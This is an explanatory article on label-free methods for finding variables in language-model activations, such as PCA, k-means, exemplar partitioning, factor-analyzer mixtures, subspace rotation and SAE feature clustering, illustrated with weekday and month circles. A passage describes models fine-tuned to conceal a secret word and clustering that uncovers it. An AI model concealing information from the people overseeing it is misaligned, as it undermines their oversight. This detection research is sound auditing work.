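# Finding Unnamed Variables in Neural Network Activations by Clustering and Geometry

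## What it means to look for a variable nobody has named

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of the work on language models (networks that predict the next word of a text) starts from a concept people already have, such as sentiment or latitude, and looks for its trace inside the network. Other researchers first look for regular shapes or groupings in the numbers a network computes, then try to work out what these represent. The best-known examples are circles on which the days of the week or the months of the year lie in calendar order. Other structures match no existing label. It is hard to tell whether such a structure is a variable, meaning a quantity or category that the network tracks, because a shape in the numbers can come from the world, from the habits of written language, or from the method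 used to find it.

### Activations, directions and shapes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model used in many of these experiments, the list has 4,096 entries, so one can treat each activation as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes in a running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The vector for "Monday" in "The meeting moved to Monday" starts out the same as for any other "Monday", and the layers then add information from the earlier words.

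A direction is a line through this space along which some property varies. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and changed a chatbot's activations along it, which made the chatbot bring up the bridge in its answers. Changing activations this way while a model runs is called steering.

Networks appear to store more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This works because most properties are absent from most tokens. For example, a two-dimensional space can hold five directions 72° apart, like the spokes of a wheel, with one property assigned to each. A token that has one of these properties at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along that property's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A later layer that ignores every reading below 0.5 will identify the property correctly. But if a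 token has two properties whose directions are not neighbours, the reading is only 0.19 along each of those directions and 0.62 along the direction between them, so the layer misses both properties and detects one that is absent. The scheme works as long as such errors are rare.

Researchers usually separate superposed directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary that usually has far more entries than x has dimensions. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction x̂ plus a penalty that pushes most of the strengths z to zero. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each token, is an SAE feature. People or other language models name it afterwards by reading the texts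 on which it is strongest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list features from an SAE trained on congressional speeches: postal reform, high-ranking military officers, and a person named Katie or Kathryn. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

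Two older methods don't need a second network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a cloud of points varies most, then the axis of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA cannot return more axes than the space has dimensions, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a key reason why interpretability researchers moved on to SAEs. Clustering groups points that are close together. Run on the activations from a page of mixed text, it might put the place names in one group and the verbs in another without being given a list of either. Researchers can cluster the activations themselves or the directions in an SAE's dictionary.

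Some concepts, such as hue and time of day, do not fit on a straight line because their values come back to where they started. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for the values of one concept lie, and its form depends on the concept. In the simple cases in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), an interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and a rectangle gives a sheet; any of these may bend through further dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a model that has to break lines of text at a fixed width. The model represents the running count of characters on a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions, which keeps different counts distinguishable without using a separate dimension for each. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere that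 corresponds to the positions of stars and constellations in the night sky. The term is used loosely, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope".

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that decides whether a circle is one variable or two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of place names, and their example of parts that never occur together is breeds of dog. A circle does not split either way, so it counts as one variable. Once you know how far east a point on it lies, at most two north–south positions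 remain. Each SAE feature is a single direction, and an SAE often covers a curved shape like this with many features, each active on a small stretch. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and it means that someone who inspects SAE features one at a time can miss the manifold.

### Probes and searches without labels

The standard way to look for a property in a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from them. To find out whether a model represents the mood of a tweet, researchers label tweets as happy or not, run them through the model and fit a linear classifier to the resulting activations. If the classifier does well on new tweets, its weights give a direction for happiness. Because the method needs labels, somebody must first define the concept well enough to build a data set for it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing can therefore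 identify only concepts that people were already looking for.

A search without labels produces concepts as outputs instead of requiring them as inputs. Peng and colleagues draw this distinction and use it to explain some poor results for SAEs. Other researchers had tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and a classifier built on SAE features did not beat a probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. But training a probe requires labels, so it cannot reveal which properties are worth labelling. Few people who study Congress, for example, would think to build a data set of speeches that mention someone named Katie.

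A variable can be unnamed in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, researchers could not have said beforehand which concept would turn up, but they recognise it at once when it does. Peng and colleagues mean this when they write of unknown concepts, and the weekday circle is an example. In the stronger sense, people have no matching concept. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which solved the task with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. They also argue that an AI that outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, such as protein structure, probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Nobody could write the labels to train a probe for such a variable, so some search without labels seems unavoidable if we want to find what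 a model knows beyond what we already know.

Labels can also supply the shape that a probe appears to find. To locate the weekday circle for their experiments, Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", a linear map from the top five principal components to the target points (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the days. These target points already place the days in calendar order around a circle. If one averaged the activations for each day and fitted such a probe to the seven averages, the best fit would account for about five-sixths of the target's variance on average even if the averages were random points, because the probe has five adjustable weights per axis and only seven points to fit. Engels and colleagues also tested the circle by intervening on it. A ring is less likely to appear by accident in a plot made without using the order of the days.

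### A worked example: the circle behind the first component

Label-free methods have blind spots too, including PCA, as a small example shows. If the seven weekdays are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, day k has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Both coordinates average to zero. The seven squared cosines add up to 3.5, as do the squared sines, so each axis has variance 3.5/7 = 1/2. The products of cosine and sine add up to zero, so the two axes are uncorrelated. PCA on these points returns the circle as its first two components, each with half the variance.

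Suppose the activations have another coordinate, intensity, which might represent how strongly a token registers as a weekday, regardless of which day it is. For each day, intensity is +1 or −1 equally often, so it has variance 1 and no correlation with the circle. The covariance matrix is then diagonal with entries 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Intensity becomes the first component, with 50% of the total variance, and the circle moves to components two and three, with 25% each. The usual plot of the first two components shows the circle edge-on, as two parallel rows of dots.

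The circle is unchanged, but PCA ranks axes only by variance. A circle of radius r has variance r²/2 along each axis, so this one would need a radius above √2 to rank ahead of intensity. With ten more unrelated properties of variance 1, it would fall to components twelve and thirteen, where few people would look, and activations from ordinary text vary in far more than eleven ways.

This happens in real models. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle was usually clearest in components two and three of a group of SAE features, because the first component was an intensity direction. The circle's radius grew with intensity, so they describe the shape as closer to a cone. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran PCA on the weekday token in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days. Differences between clock hours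 accounted for 99% of the variance along the first component, and the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third.

### Three questions about any find

A ring found by a search may come from chance or from the method itself. For the days of the week, the odds of a chance result can be counted. Seven points sorted by angle around their centre have 360 possible cyclic orders, ignoring direction and starting point, so random points would fall into calendar order about once in 360 tries. Five components make ten pairs to plot, and a researcher who looks at all ten and shows the best raises the odds to as much as one in 36. Twelve months have almost 20 million cyclic orders, so a month circle is much stronger evidence against chance than a weekday circle. This count is not available for an unnamed variable, because nobody has a correct order to check against. It also doesn't cover structure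 that the method produces by itself. Testing for that requires running the same procedure on a null model, meaning data or a network built to lack the structure.

A separate question is whether the structure corresponds to something in the world. For the sphere of stars, we can check this against astronomers' measurements of where the stars are. But language models learn from text, whose regularities only partly follow the world. An arrangement of the weekday names could reflect the order of the days or just the words that the names tend to appear with. We can't distinguish these explanations from the activations alone, without an outside measurement or inputs for which the two explanations predict different results.

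A model may not use a structure that researchers find in its activations. Llama-3.1-8B holds months and weekdays in circles, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it doesn't answer "what month is six months after August?" by turning the month circle through half a revolution. It adds six and eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and converts 14 into February in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. So a model can hold months in a circle that matches the calendar without rotating that circle to do the arithmetic. Whether a model uses a structure also depends on the place in the computation and the task. Engels and colleagues changed the answers of two other models, Mistral 7B and Llama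 3 8B, by moving the point on the circle early in the computation. The two results may well be compatible, if the circle represents the starting day and other parts of the model do the sum. Probes have the same limitation, since researchers can train one successfully on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

### Three things people call an artifact

A shape may be called an artifact because the analysis produced it. Gupta and colleagues, following earlier work, average the model's activations for each weekday, which gives seven points, and then fit a smooth closed curve through them in calendar order. The arcs between the points come from the interpolation, which would draw an equally smooth curve through seven random points. In natural text, Gupta and colleagues found activations clustered at the seven days and none on the arcs, though a reader who sees the finished ring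 may assume the model can be in a state halfway from Monday to Tuesday.

Others who call such a shape an artifact mean that the network inherited it from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, and that this is enough to produce a circle even in simple models that learn from co-occurrence counts alone. The circle is really in the activations, so a better analysis won't remove it. Whether it should be called an artifact depends on what one hoped to learn. The circle alone does not prove that the model has worked out how calendars function.

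The last meaning concerns the researcher's choice of tokens. Bhalla and colleagues take a concept such as temperature, age or colour, write a sentence template with a slot for it, fill the slot with many values and run PCA on the activations. Hardly anything except the concept varies across these sentences, so the leading components mostly reflect it. Karkada and colleagues also choose a set of words, such as the months, and subtract the set's average before examining the geometry, which removes whatever the words have in common. The resulting shapes are real and may affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues report that the output changes smoothly when they steer along theirs. But the procedure cannot show how large the shape is compared with everything else in the activations, and it cannot find a concept that nobody chose. Even the order of the components depends on the choice. If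 Gupta and colleagues had put the same hour in every sentence, there would have been no clock axis, and only the weekday would have varied.

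## Searching the activations directly: components, clusters and subspaces

Every search on raw activations starts from a table in which each row is a token and each column is a dimension of the activation space. To build it, a researcher runs the model on some text and records the activations at one layer for some or all of the tokens. PCA finds the few directions along which the rows vary most, and clustering sorts the rows into groups. A mixture of factor analyzers does both at once, fitting separate directions to each group. Subspace partitioning rotates the axes of the activation space and divides them into blocks. None of these methods needs labels, but the researcher has to choose the settings for each, as well as the text, tokens and layer.

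### Principal components

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, marks a token's position by adding a learned vector to it, one for each of 1,024 positions. These vectors can be studied without choosing any text. In an early example, Adam Yedidia ran PCA on them and reported in a 2023 post, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, that the positions follow a helix when plotted on the leading three components. The variable was easy to name because each vector's row number in the embedding matrix is its position. The helix is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 handles position, since PCA turns many smoothly changing sequences into wave-like components.

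For ordinary activations, someone has to choose which tokens go into the table. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, have the model generate them. They take one prompt, such as a request for a team message celebrating a project launch, and sample 30 answers with the randomness turned up. They average the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens of each answer and run PCA on the resulting 30 points. Because the prompt is fixed, the points differ only because the answers do. For each of the first two components, they generate new answers while pushing the activations one way along the component and then the other. A second model, Llama-3-8B, compares the two texts and names the difference. For the launch message, pushing one way along one component produced "Hey Team!", pushing the other way produced "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the label was "Formality".

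To check the labels, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a control that somebody had asked for, compared with 38.4% for PCA on embeddings of the answers' text, without the model's activations. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the activation axes matched, and the leading components mostly reflected formatting. As with the circle behind the first component, a search that keeps two components will miss style if it varies less than layout.

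The 72.8% depends a good deal on the matching rule, which counts two labels as a match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.65. In the single run where Mallavarapu and Gu varied this threshold, precision was 80% at 0.40, 62.5% at 0.65 and 25% when the words had to be identical. Each person asked for about four controls per prompt, so a common label like "Formality" has about thirty chances of matching. The labelling model is also told to name a stylistic difference in exactly one word, so an axis that mainly tracks answer length can still get a style label. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that some of their components may partly be such proxies. When they repeated the search with nine random seeds, they found the same axes 82.5% of the time, but they compared the axes by label and did not check whether the directions matched.

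Averaging activations over an answer keeps whatever is constant throughout it, such as tone, and blurs whatever changes from word to word. For example, an answer that mentions all seven weekdays once would have an average near the centre of the weekday circle.

### Clusters

The standard clustering method, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. It places k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k clusters whatever the data look like. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and k is 3, the tightest grouping is two pairs of neighbouring days and one set of three consecutive days. Seven such groupings are equally tight, so one run may put Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday together and the next may put Wednesday, Thursday and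 Friday together. Someone who saw only the first result might look for a reason why the model groups those three days. With k = 7 each day gets its own cluster, but the user has to compare the cluster centres to see that they lie on a ring.

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) clusters activations using a distance threshold instead of a preset number of clusters. The procedure first samples some activations, subtracts a common centre from each, scales the results to length 1 and measures the cosine distances between pairs. The user picks a percentile of these distances as the threshold. The procedure then reads through a long stream of activations. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example, called an exemplar, if that exemplar is within the threshold. Otherwise, the activation becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole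 batch (16,384 activations in the main setup) adds no new exemplars.

Activations in the residual stream share a large common offset, so without centring nearly every pair would look similar. Cosine distance ignores the length of activations, which suits the usual assumption that features are directions but discards anything the model encodes in their length. The exemplars stay fixed because running averages drift as clusters grow. Rumbelow found that clusters built around such averages often converged on the overall mean and absorbed most of the activations.

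The number of regions now comes from the data, but only once someone has set the threshold. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on text from the Pile (a large public collection), Rumbelow reports:

| Threshold (percentile of distances) | Regions | Accuracy of a classifier on region membership, relative to a probe on full activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 203 | 82% |
| 4th | 1,193 | 85% |
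| 2nd | 5,129 | 89% |
| 1st | 20,295 | 90.5% |

Moving the threshold from the tenth percentile to the first multiplies the number of regions by a hundred, so the layer has no single correct number of clusters. The number of regions also depends on the corpus. At layer 20, with the threshold fixed, chat transcripts filled 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and code 42.

The partition also depends on the arbitrary order in which activations arrive, because the first activation in a region becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt the partitions with five random orders and matched up the regions. Their average directions agreed with a cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 for the most stable fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 for the least stable fifth. The score D = log₁₀(n·c²) estimates a region's stability from a single build, where n is the number of members and c is their coherence, which is 1 if all members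 point the same way. A region of 1,000 members with coherence 0.5 scores 2.4, and a tight region of five members with coherence 0.95 scores 0.65. D correlates at about 0.68 with the measured stability, which is good enough for setting aside the worst regions before interpreting them.

To test whether the regions correspond to anything, Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark of 500 named concepts with example texts. For each concept, the procedure uses 144 labelled texts to pick the region that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it, then scores that region on new texts. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. At the best threshold the regions average 0.937. The same selection procedure on SAE features gives 0.911, and a probe trained on the labels gives 0.946. But a classifier that uses only the words in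 the text reaches 0.931, so vocabulary alone nearly solves this benchmark. Using labels to choose the best of 5,796 regions is also a mild form of training. The score falls to 0.832 when each region is represented by its exemplar instead of the average of its members.

Another of Rumbelow's experiments comes closer to a search for something unnamed. Other researchers had fine-tuned 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it to give hints about a secret word, different in each version, without ever writing it. Rumbelow recorded activations at two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, in both the fine-tuned version and the original model reading the same transcripts, and kept the regions that contained only fine-tuned activations. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four vocabulary items closest to the average of at least one of these regions. Nothing related turned up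 for "rock" or "salt". Rumbelow selected the regions without using the secret word, so this is a search without labels, but a person who didn't know the word would still have to work out which region held it.

A region also can't separate properties that occur together. Each activation belongs to exactly one region, and Rumbelow explains that the properties with the largest weight determine which one. A coarse partition might have one region per colour word. A finer partition would split each colour by language, and a still finer one would also split by grammatical role, but no region would represent "French" alone.

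### Regions with directions inside them

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a statistical model that also describes how the members of a cluster differ from one another. A mixture of factor analyzers treats each activation as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

The model assumes that each activation comes from one of several regions, some more likely than others. An activation from region k is the sum of the region's centre μ_k, a weighted combination of the few columns of a matrix W_k, and independent noise in every dimension. The columns, called loadings, are the directions in which the region's members vary, and their weights z are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training adjusts the centres, loadings, noise levels and region probabilities to make the recorded activations as likely as possible.

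Given an activation x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced it. Within region k, the best estimate of z is (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ), where W and μ belong to that region and Ψ holds the noise variances. Multiplying this estimate by W gives the estimated offset from the region's centre, μ.

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from k-means. Suppose two equally common regions have centres at (0, 0) and (3, 2.5), and each has one loading, (2, 0), and noise of variance 1. Members of either region have variance 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the first centre and 2.5 from the second, so k-means assigns it to the second. The factor model divides each squared distance by the variance in that direction, which gives 9/5 = 1.8 for the first region and 6.25/1 = 6.25 for the second. The first region is therefore more likely, with odds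 of e^((6.25 − 1.8)/2), or about nine to one. For that region, the estimate of z is 2 × 3/(1 + 4) = 1.2, which puts the point 2.4 units to the right of the centre, and the model treats the remaining 0.6 as noise.

Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve of these mixtures to 100 million activations each, at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama that covered the word "National" in many contexts, with loadings that separated sports leagues, government committees and registers of historic places. Others were broad, such as a region for film and television genres. Using more regions made them narrower, especially in Gemma, where they shifted towards single tokens. Most of Llama's regions remained thematic even at 32,000.

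Larger concepts often cover several regions. For example, the regions for happiness and surprise lie in a neighbourhood of emotions. A language model judged whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. SAE features tile a manifold in a similar way, and in both cases someone has to group the parts afterwards.

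The loadings require more careful interpretation than the regions. Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves does not change how well the model fits, so the data determine the subspace the loadings span but not the individual loadings. Shafran and colleagues point this out, but they still classify individual loadings as semantic or syntactic. Their human annotators agreed only weakly on this task, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

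They then tested whether the pieces locate variables that the model uses. In one set of tasks, called RAVEL, the variable is a fact about a place, such as its continent. They replace the part of the activation thought to carry the continent with the same part from a run about another place, and check whether the answer about the continent changes while other answers stay the same. On Gemma the mixture scored 85.7 for continents, against 71.7 for an SAE, 70.0 for PCA and 84.2 for distributed alignment search, a method that uses labels to find the right subspace. In a second task, the variable is which option of a multiple-choice question holds the correct answer. The mixture scored 80.2 on Gemma, well below the 92.0 for distributed alignment search. On Llama it scored 70.5, below PCA's 74.3.

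These results involve more supervision than they appear to. Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training prompts instead of using the large mixtures, and they used labels to learn which pieces to swap. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer for the whole space did as well as the mixture, so dividing the space into regions didn't help there. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma, the single analyzer scored only 35.0 against the mixture's 80.2, which is good evidence that this variable needs local directions. The layer mattered as much as the method. The mixture's multiple-choice score on Gemma was 36.1 at layer 16 and 80.3 at layer 17. The published comparison uses the best layer, but a search for an unnamed variable has no such score for choosing the layer.

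Shafran and colleagues also used the large mixtures for steering. They moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ_k, while the model continued the words "I think that". Another model rated the result for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's theme. The median score was roughly twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either method. The centres are points in activation space, and they were less effective as directions. When the researchers added a multiple of the centre instead of moving towards it, the average score of the 32,000-region mixture in a Gemma test fell from 0.24 to 0.12 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

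### Splitting the space into subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for sets of dimensions that each hold one variable for all tokens, rather than for clusters of tokens. They observe that many properties exclude one another. For example, if the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word. Superposition works well for such alternatives, whereas properties that often occur together need separate dimensions. Each variable should therefore have its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

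Their method multiplies every activation h by a matrix R that can only rotate or reflect, and cuts the result into blocks of coordinates. Within each block it finds every activation's nearest neighbour, and it trains R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_n*^(s)),

where N is the number of activations, ĥ_n^(s) is block s of the rotated activation n, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block. It seems odd that shorter distances should separate variables. But suppose a model holds the weekday on a circle in one plane and the hour on a circle in another, and we record one activation for each of the 7 × 24 = 168 combinations. If the blocks match the planes, the 168 points pile up on 7 spots in one block and 24 in the other. If each block instead mixes one coordinate of the weekday circle with one of the hour circle, the points spread over 52 spots in one block and 91 in the other (some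 days share a cosine, and some hours share a sine or cosine). With a little noise added, points that share a spot with many others have closer neighbours, so training favours the first arrangement.

To set the block sizes, Huang and Hahn start with small equal blocks and regularly estimate the mutual information between pairs, which is how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about the other. They merge any pair above a threshold and keep training until no pair exceeds it. The user still chooses the starting size, the threshold and the distance measure. Huang and Hahn trained with Euclidean distance because cosine similarity did worse in early trials.

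Huang and Hahn evaluated the blocks on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had worked out how the model performs certain tasks. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The known mechanism uses intermediate variables, such as the position of the repeated name. They changed one of these variables in the input, copied the resulting activation into the original run one block at a time, and measured how much the output changed. If a block holds the variable, nearly all the effect should come from that block. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every block has the same effect and approaches 1 when a single block has all of it.

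Across five variables and three ways of adjusting for block size, the learned blocks averaged 0.71. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Subspaces built by clustering SAE features averaged 0.56, the better of two PCA arrangements 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21. On two of the five variables, though, the SAE clusters concentrated the effect more than the learned blocks did, at least before the adjustment for block size. The 0.71 comes from the best settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using these same tests, so it is probably a little too high. But the training never used the five variables, and the gap to a random rotation is far too large for the choice of settings alone to explain.

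Inspecting the blocks revealed variables that nobody had specified. At one layer, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. Blocks generally kept their roles across inputs, though some changed meaning with context and a few small ones had no clear interpretation. Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement about a well-known person and asked it to repeat the fact. A 256-dimensional block mattered when the model relied on what it had learned in training, and a 64-dimensional block mattered when it copied from the text.

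But the method is too coarse to isolate something like the weekday circle. Its blocks started at 32 dimensions or more, so a circle that needs two dimensions would share its block with at least 30 others. Huang and Hahn suggest that variables with few values, such as sentiment, may occupy tiny subspaces, and they expect that more computing power would allow finer partitions. The method also assumes that variables are at right angles to each other. If two of them overlap, no rotation can separate them.

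### How the choice of tokens supplies the labels

The famous circles mostly come from tables that contain only the relevant words. In a table of weekday names, a circle of radius 1 has variance 1/2 along each axis. If one token in a thousand in ordinary text is a weekday name and all others lie at the circle's centre, the variance along each axis drops to 0.0005, and the radius would have to be about 32 times larger to make up the difference. Clustering the features of an SAE avoids some of this dilution because a rare concept can still have features of its own. PCA on raw activations relies heavily on the word list, which specifies in advance which tokens belong together. Colouring the plot by day then shows the reader what order to look for.

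The selection can be less obvious than a word list. Rumbelow also built partitions from the last token of 1,176 harmful requests and 1,176 harmless ones. At the best layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 99% of the harmful requests fell into regions with no harmless ones, against at most 23% at any layer of the untuned model. Clustering the same requests by their words put only 27% in such regions, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the separation. The procedure used no labels, but half of the requests were harmful, which made harmfulness one of the largest differences in the data. A partition of ordinary text might have had no such regions.

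Researchers can also supply the concept through the prompt. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same question before every input, such as whether an object can be found in the desert, and measure how the question shifts the activation. They call this unsupervised because the model's own yes and no answers, rather than human labels, sort the inputs. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the shift predicted the model's answers about the desert with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the activation without the question. Steering along the difference between the yes and no groups turned 11 or 12 out of 12 neutral objects, such as a piano, from no to yes. But the question names the concept, and 20 of the 80 objects were desert objects that the researchers had picked, so the experiment is a way to study how a model judges a concept that someone already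 has in mind. The measurement also comes from the last layer, just before the model answers, where steering towards the yes group acts almost directly on the scores of the words "yes" and "no".

*Shape Happens* (Tiblias et al., 2025) uses supervised multi-dimensional scaling to compare how well candidate shapes fit labelled activations, such as those for dates. Each shape implies a distance between any two labels. For example, January and December are eleven steps apart on a line but one step apart on a circle. For each shape, the method looks for the linear projection of the activations whose distances best match the implied ones, then compares the errors that remain. A good fit for the circle is more informative than a single plot that looks round, because the method also tests a line and separate clusters. Like a probe, the method needs labels, so it cannot search for an unnamed variable.

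## Grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder

Searching from SAE features requires no list of weekday names, but an SAE splits a curved variable across many features. To find the weekday circle this way, a researcher has to work out which of tens of thousands of features belong together, without knowing that the circle exists.

### Why one circle takes many features

Consider activations that lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero. SAE strengths can't be negative, so two perpendicular features can't reproduce the whole circle, but four features pointing east, north, west and south can. A point due northeast then needs a strength of 0.71 on east and 0.71 on north. The training loss penalizes the sum of the strengths, which is 1.41 here. If the dictionary also had a feature pointing northeast, that feature alone would reproduce the point at strength 1. No set of features can reproduce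 it with a smaller sum, because the strengths of unit-length features always add up to at least the length of the vector they produce. The penalty is therefore lowest when every point on the circle has a feature pointing directly at it. Adding features on the circle lowers the loss, and the only limit is that other concepts need features too.

If only one feature can be active at a time and n features are evenly spaced around a unit circle, the worst reconstruction error is sin(180°/n). That is 0.71 with four features, 0.43 with seven and 0.10 with 32. Seven features would be enough if the activations fell only at the points for the seven days, as Gupta and colleagues found in natural text. A variable that takes every value in a range, such as temperature, needs more.

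Engels and colleagues trained tiny SAEs on points from a single circle. In an SAE with two entries, both entries were active on every point, and the SAE added a constant offset to shift the circle. An SAE with ten entries spread them around the circle, and only some were active on any one point. Rotating all ten by the same angle would work equally well, so there is no single correct set of directions.

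Bhalla and colleagues think this explains two familiar complaints about SAEs. The first is that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features. When they compared SAEs of several designs trained on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the feature directions matched poorly from one SAE to the next, but the feature strengths on tokens from a given manifold matched well. The second is that steering along a single feature often works badly. For example, adding Monday's direction at full strength to a Tuesday point on the unit circle gives a vector of length 1.8 that points halfway between the two days and ends well outside the circle.

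### Clustering by direction

In 2024, Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such sets by grouping features that point in similar directions. This can group features spaced around a circle, even though those on opposite sides have a cosine of −1, because links between close neighbours connect the whole circle. For example, seven features spaced 51° apart have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a rule that links features with a cosine above 0.5 would join all seven. Unrelated features tend to be nearly perpendicular, so few links should run from one circle to another.

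"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups the roughly 25,000 features of an existing GPT-2 layer 7 SAE with spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The number of groups must be set in advance, and the paper uses 1,000. Mistral's SAE had 65,536 features, too many for this method, so the paper instead links each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, deletes links below 0.5, and treats each set of features that is still connected as a cluster. This gives about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 features. If the cutoff is too low, all the features merge into a single cluster, and if it is too high, every feature is left on its own. The weekday cluster appears over a fairly wide range in between.

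The next step isolates what each cluster contributes. Engels and colleagues ran many activations through the SAE, set every feature outside the cluster to zero, and added up what was left. They skipped tokens on which no feature in the cluster was active. PCA on these partial reconstructions captures only the cluster's variation, so unrelated variation in the text no longer obscures a structure such as the circle of weekdays. In a test on artificial data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space, the procedure recovered both almost exactly. However, the researchers had set the number of clusters to two, and the data contained nothing but the circles.

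They then looked at plots by hand. Among about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Among about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters, they found days and months again, but nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also included tokens for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January. These extra points are better evidence than the seven days alone, because nobody had fitted them to a position and both fell where the calendar puts them. Moving a point around the Mistral weekday circle found by this search also changed the model's answers to weekday questions.

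### Two scores for irreducibility

A person can't inspect every cluster in every model, so Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two numbers that a computer can calculate for a cloud of points f in a plane. The separability index measures whether the cloud splits into independent parts:

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the two coordinates after a rotation, I is their mutual information, and the minimum runs over all rotations. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, the index is 0. The program tries 1,000 angles. At each one it sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid, estimates the probability p(a, b) of each cell from the counts, and computes Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

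The ε-mixture index measures whether the cloud consists of parts that never occur together:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), with the maximum over all v and c.

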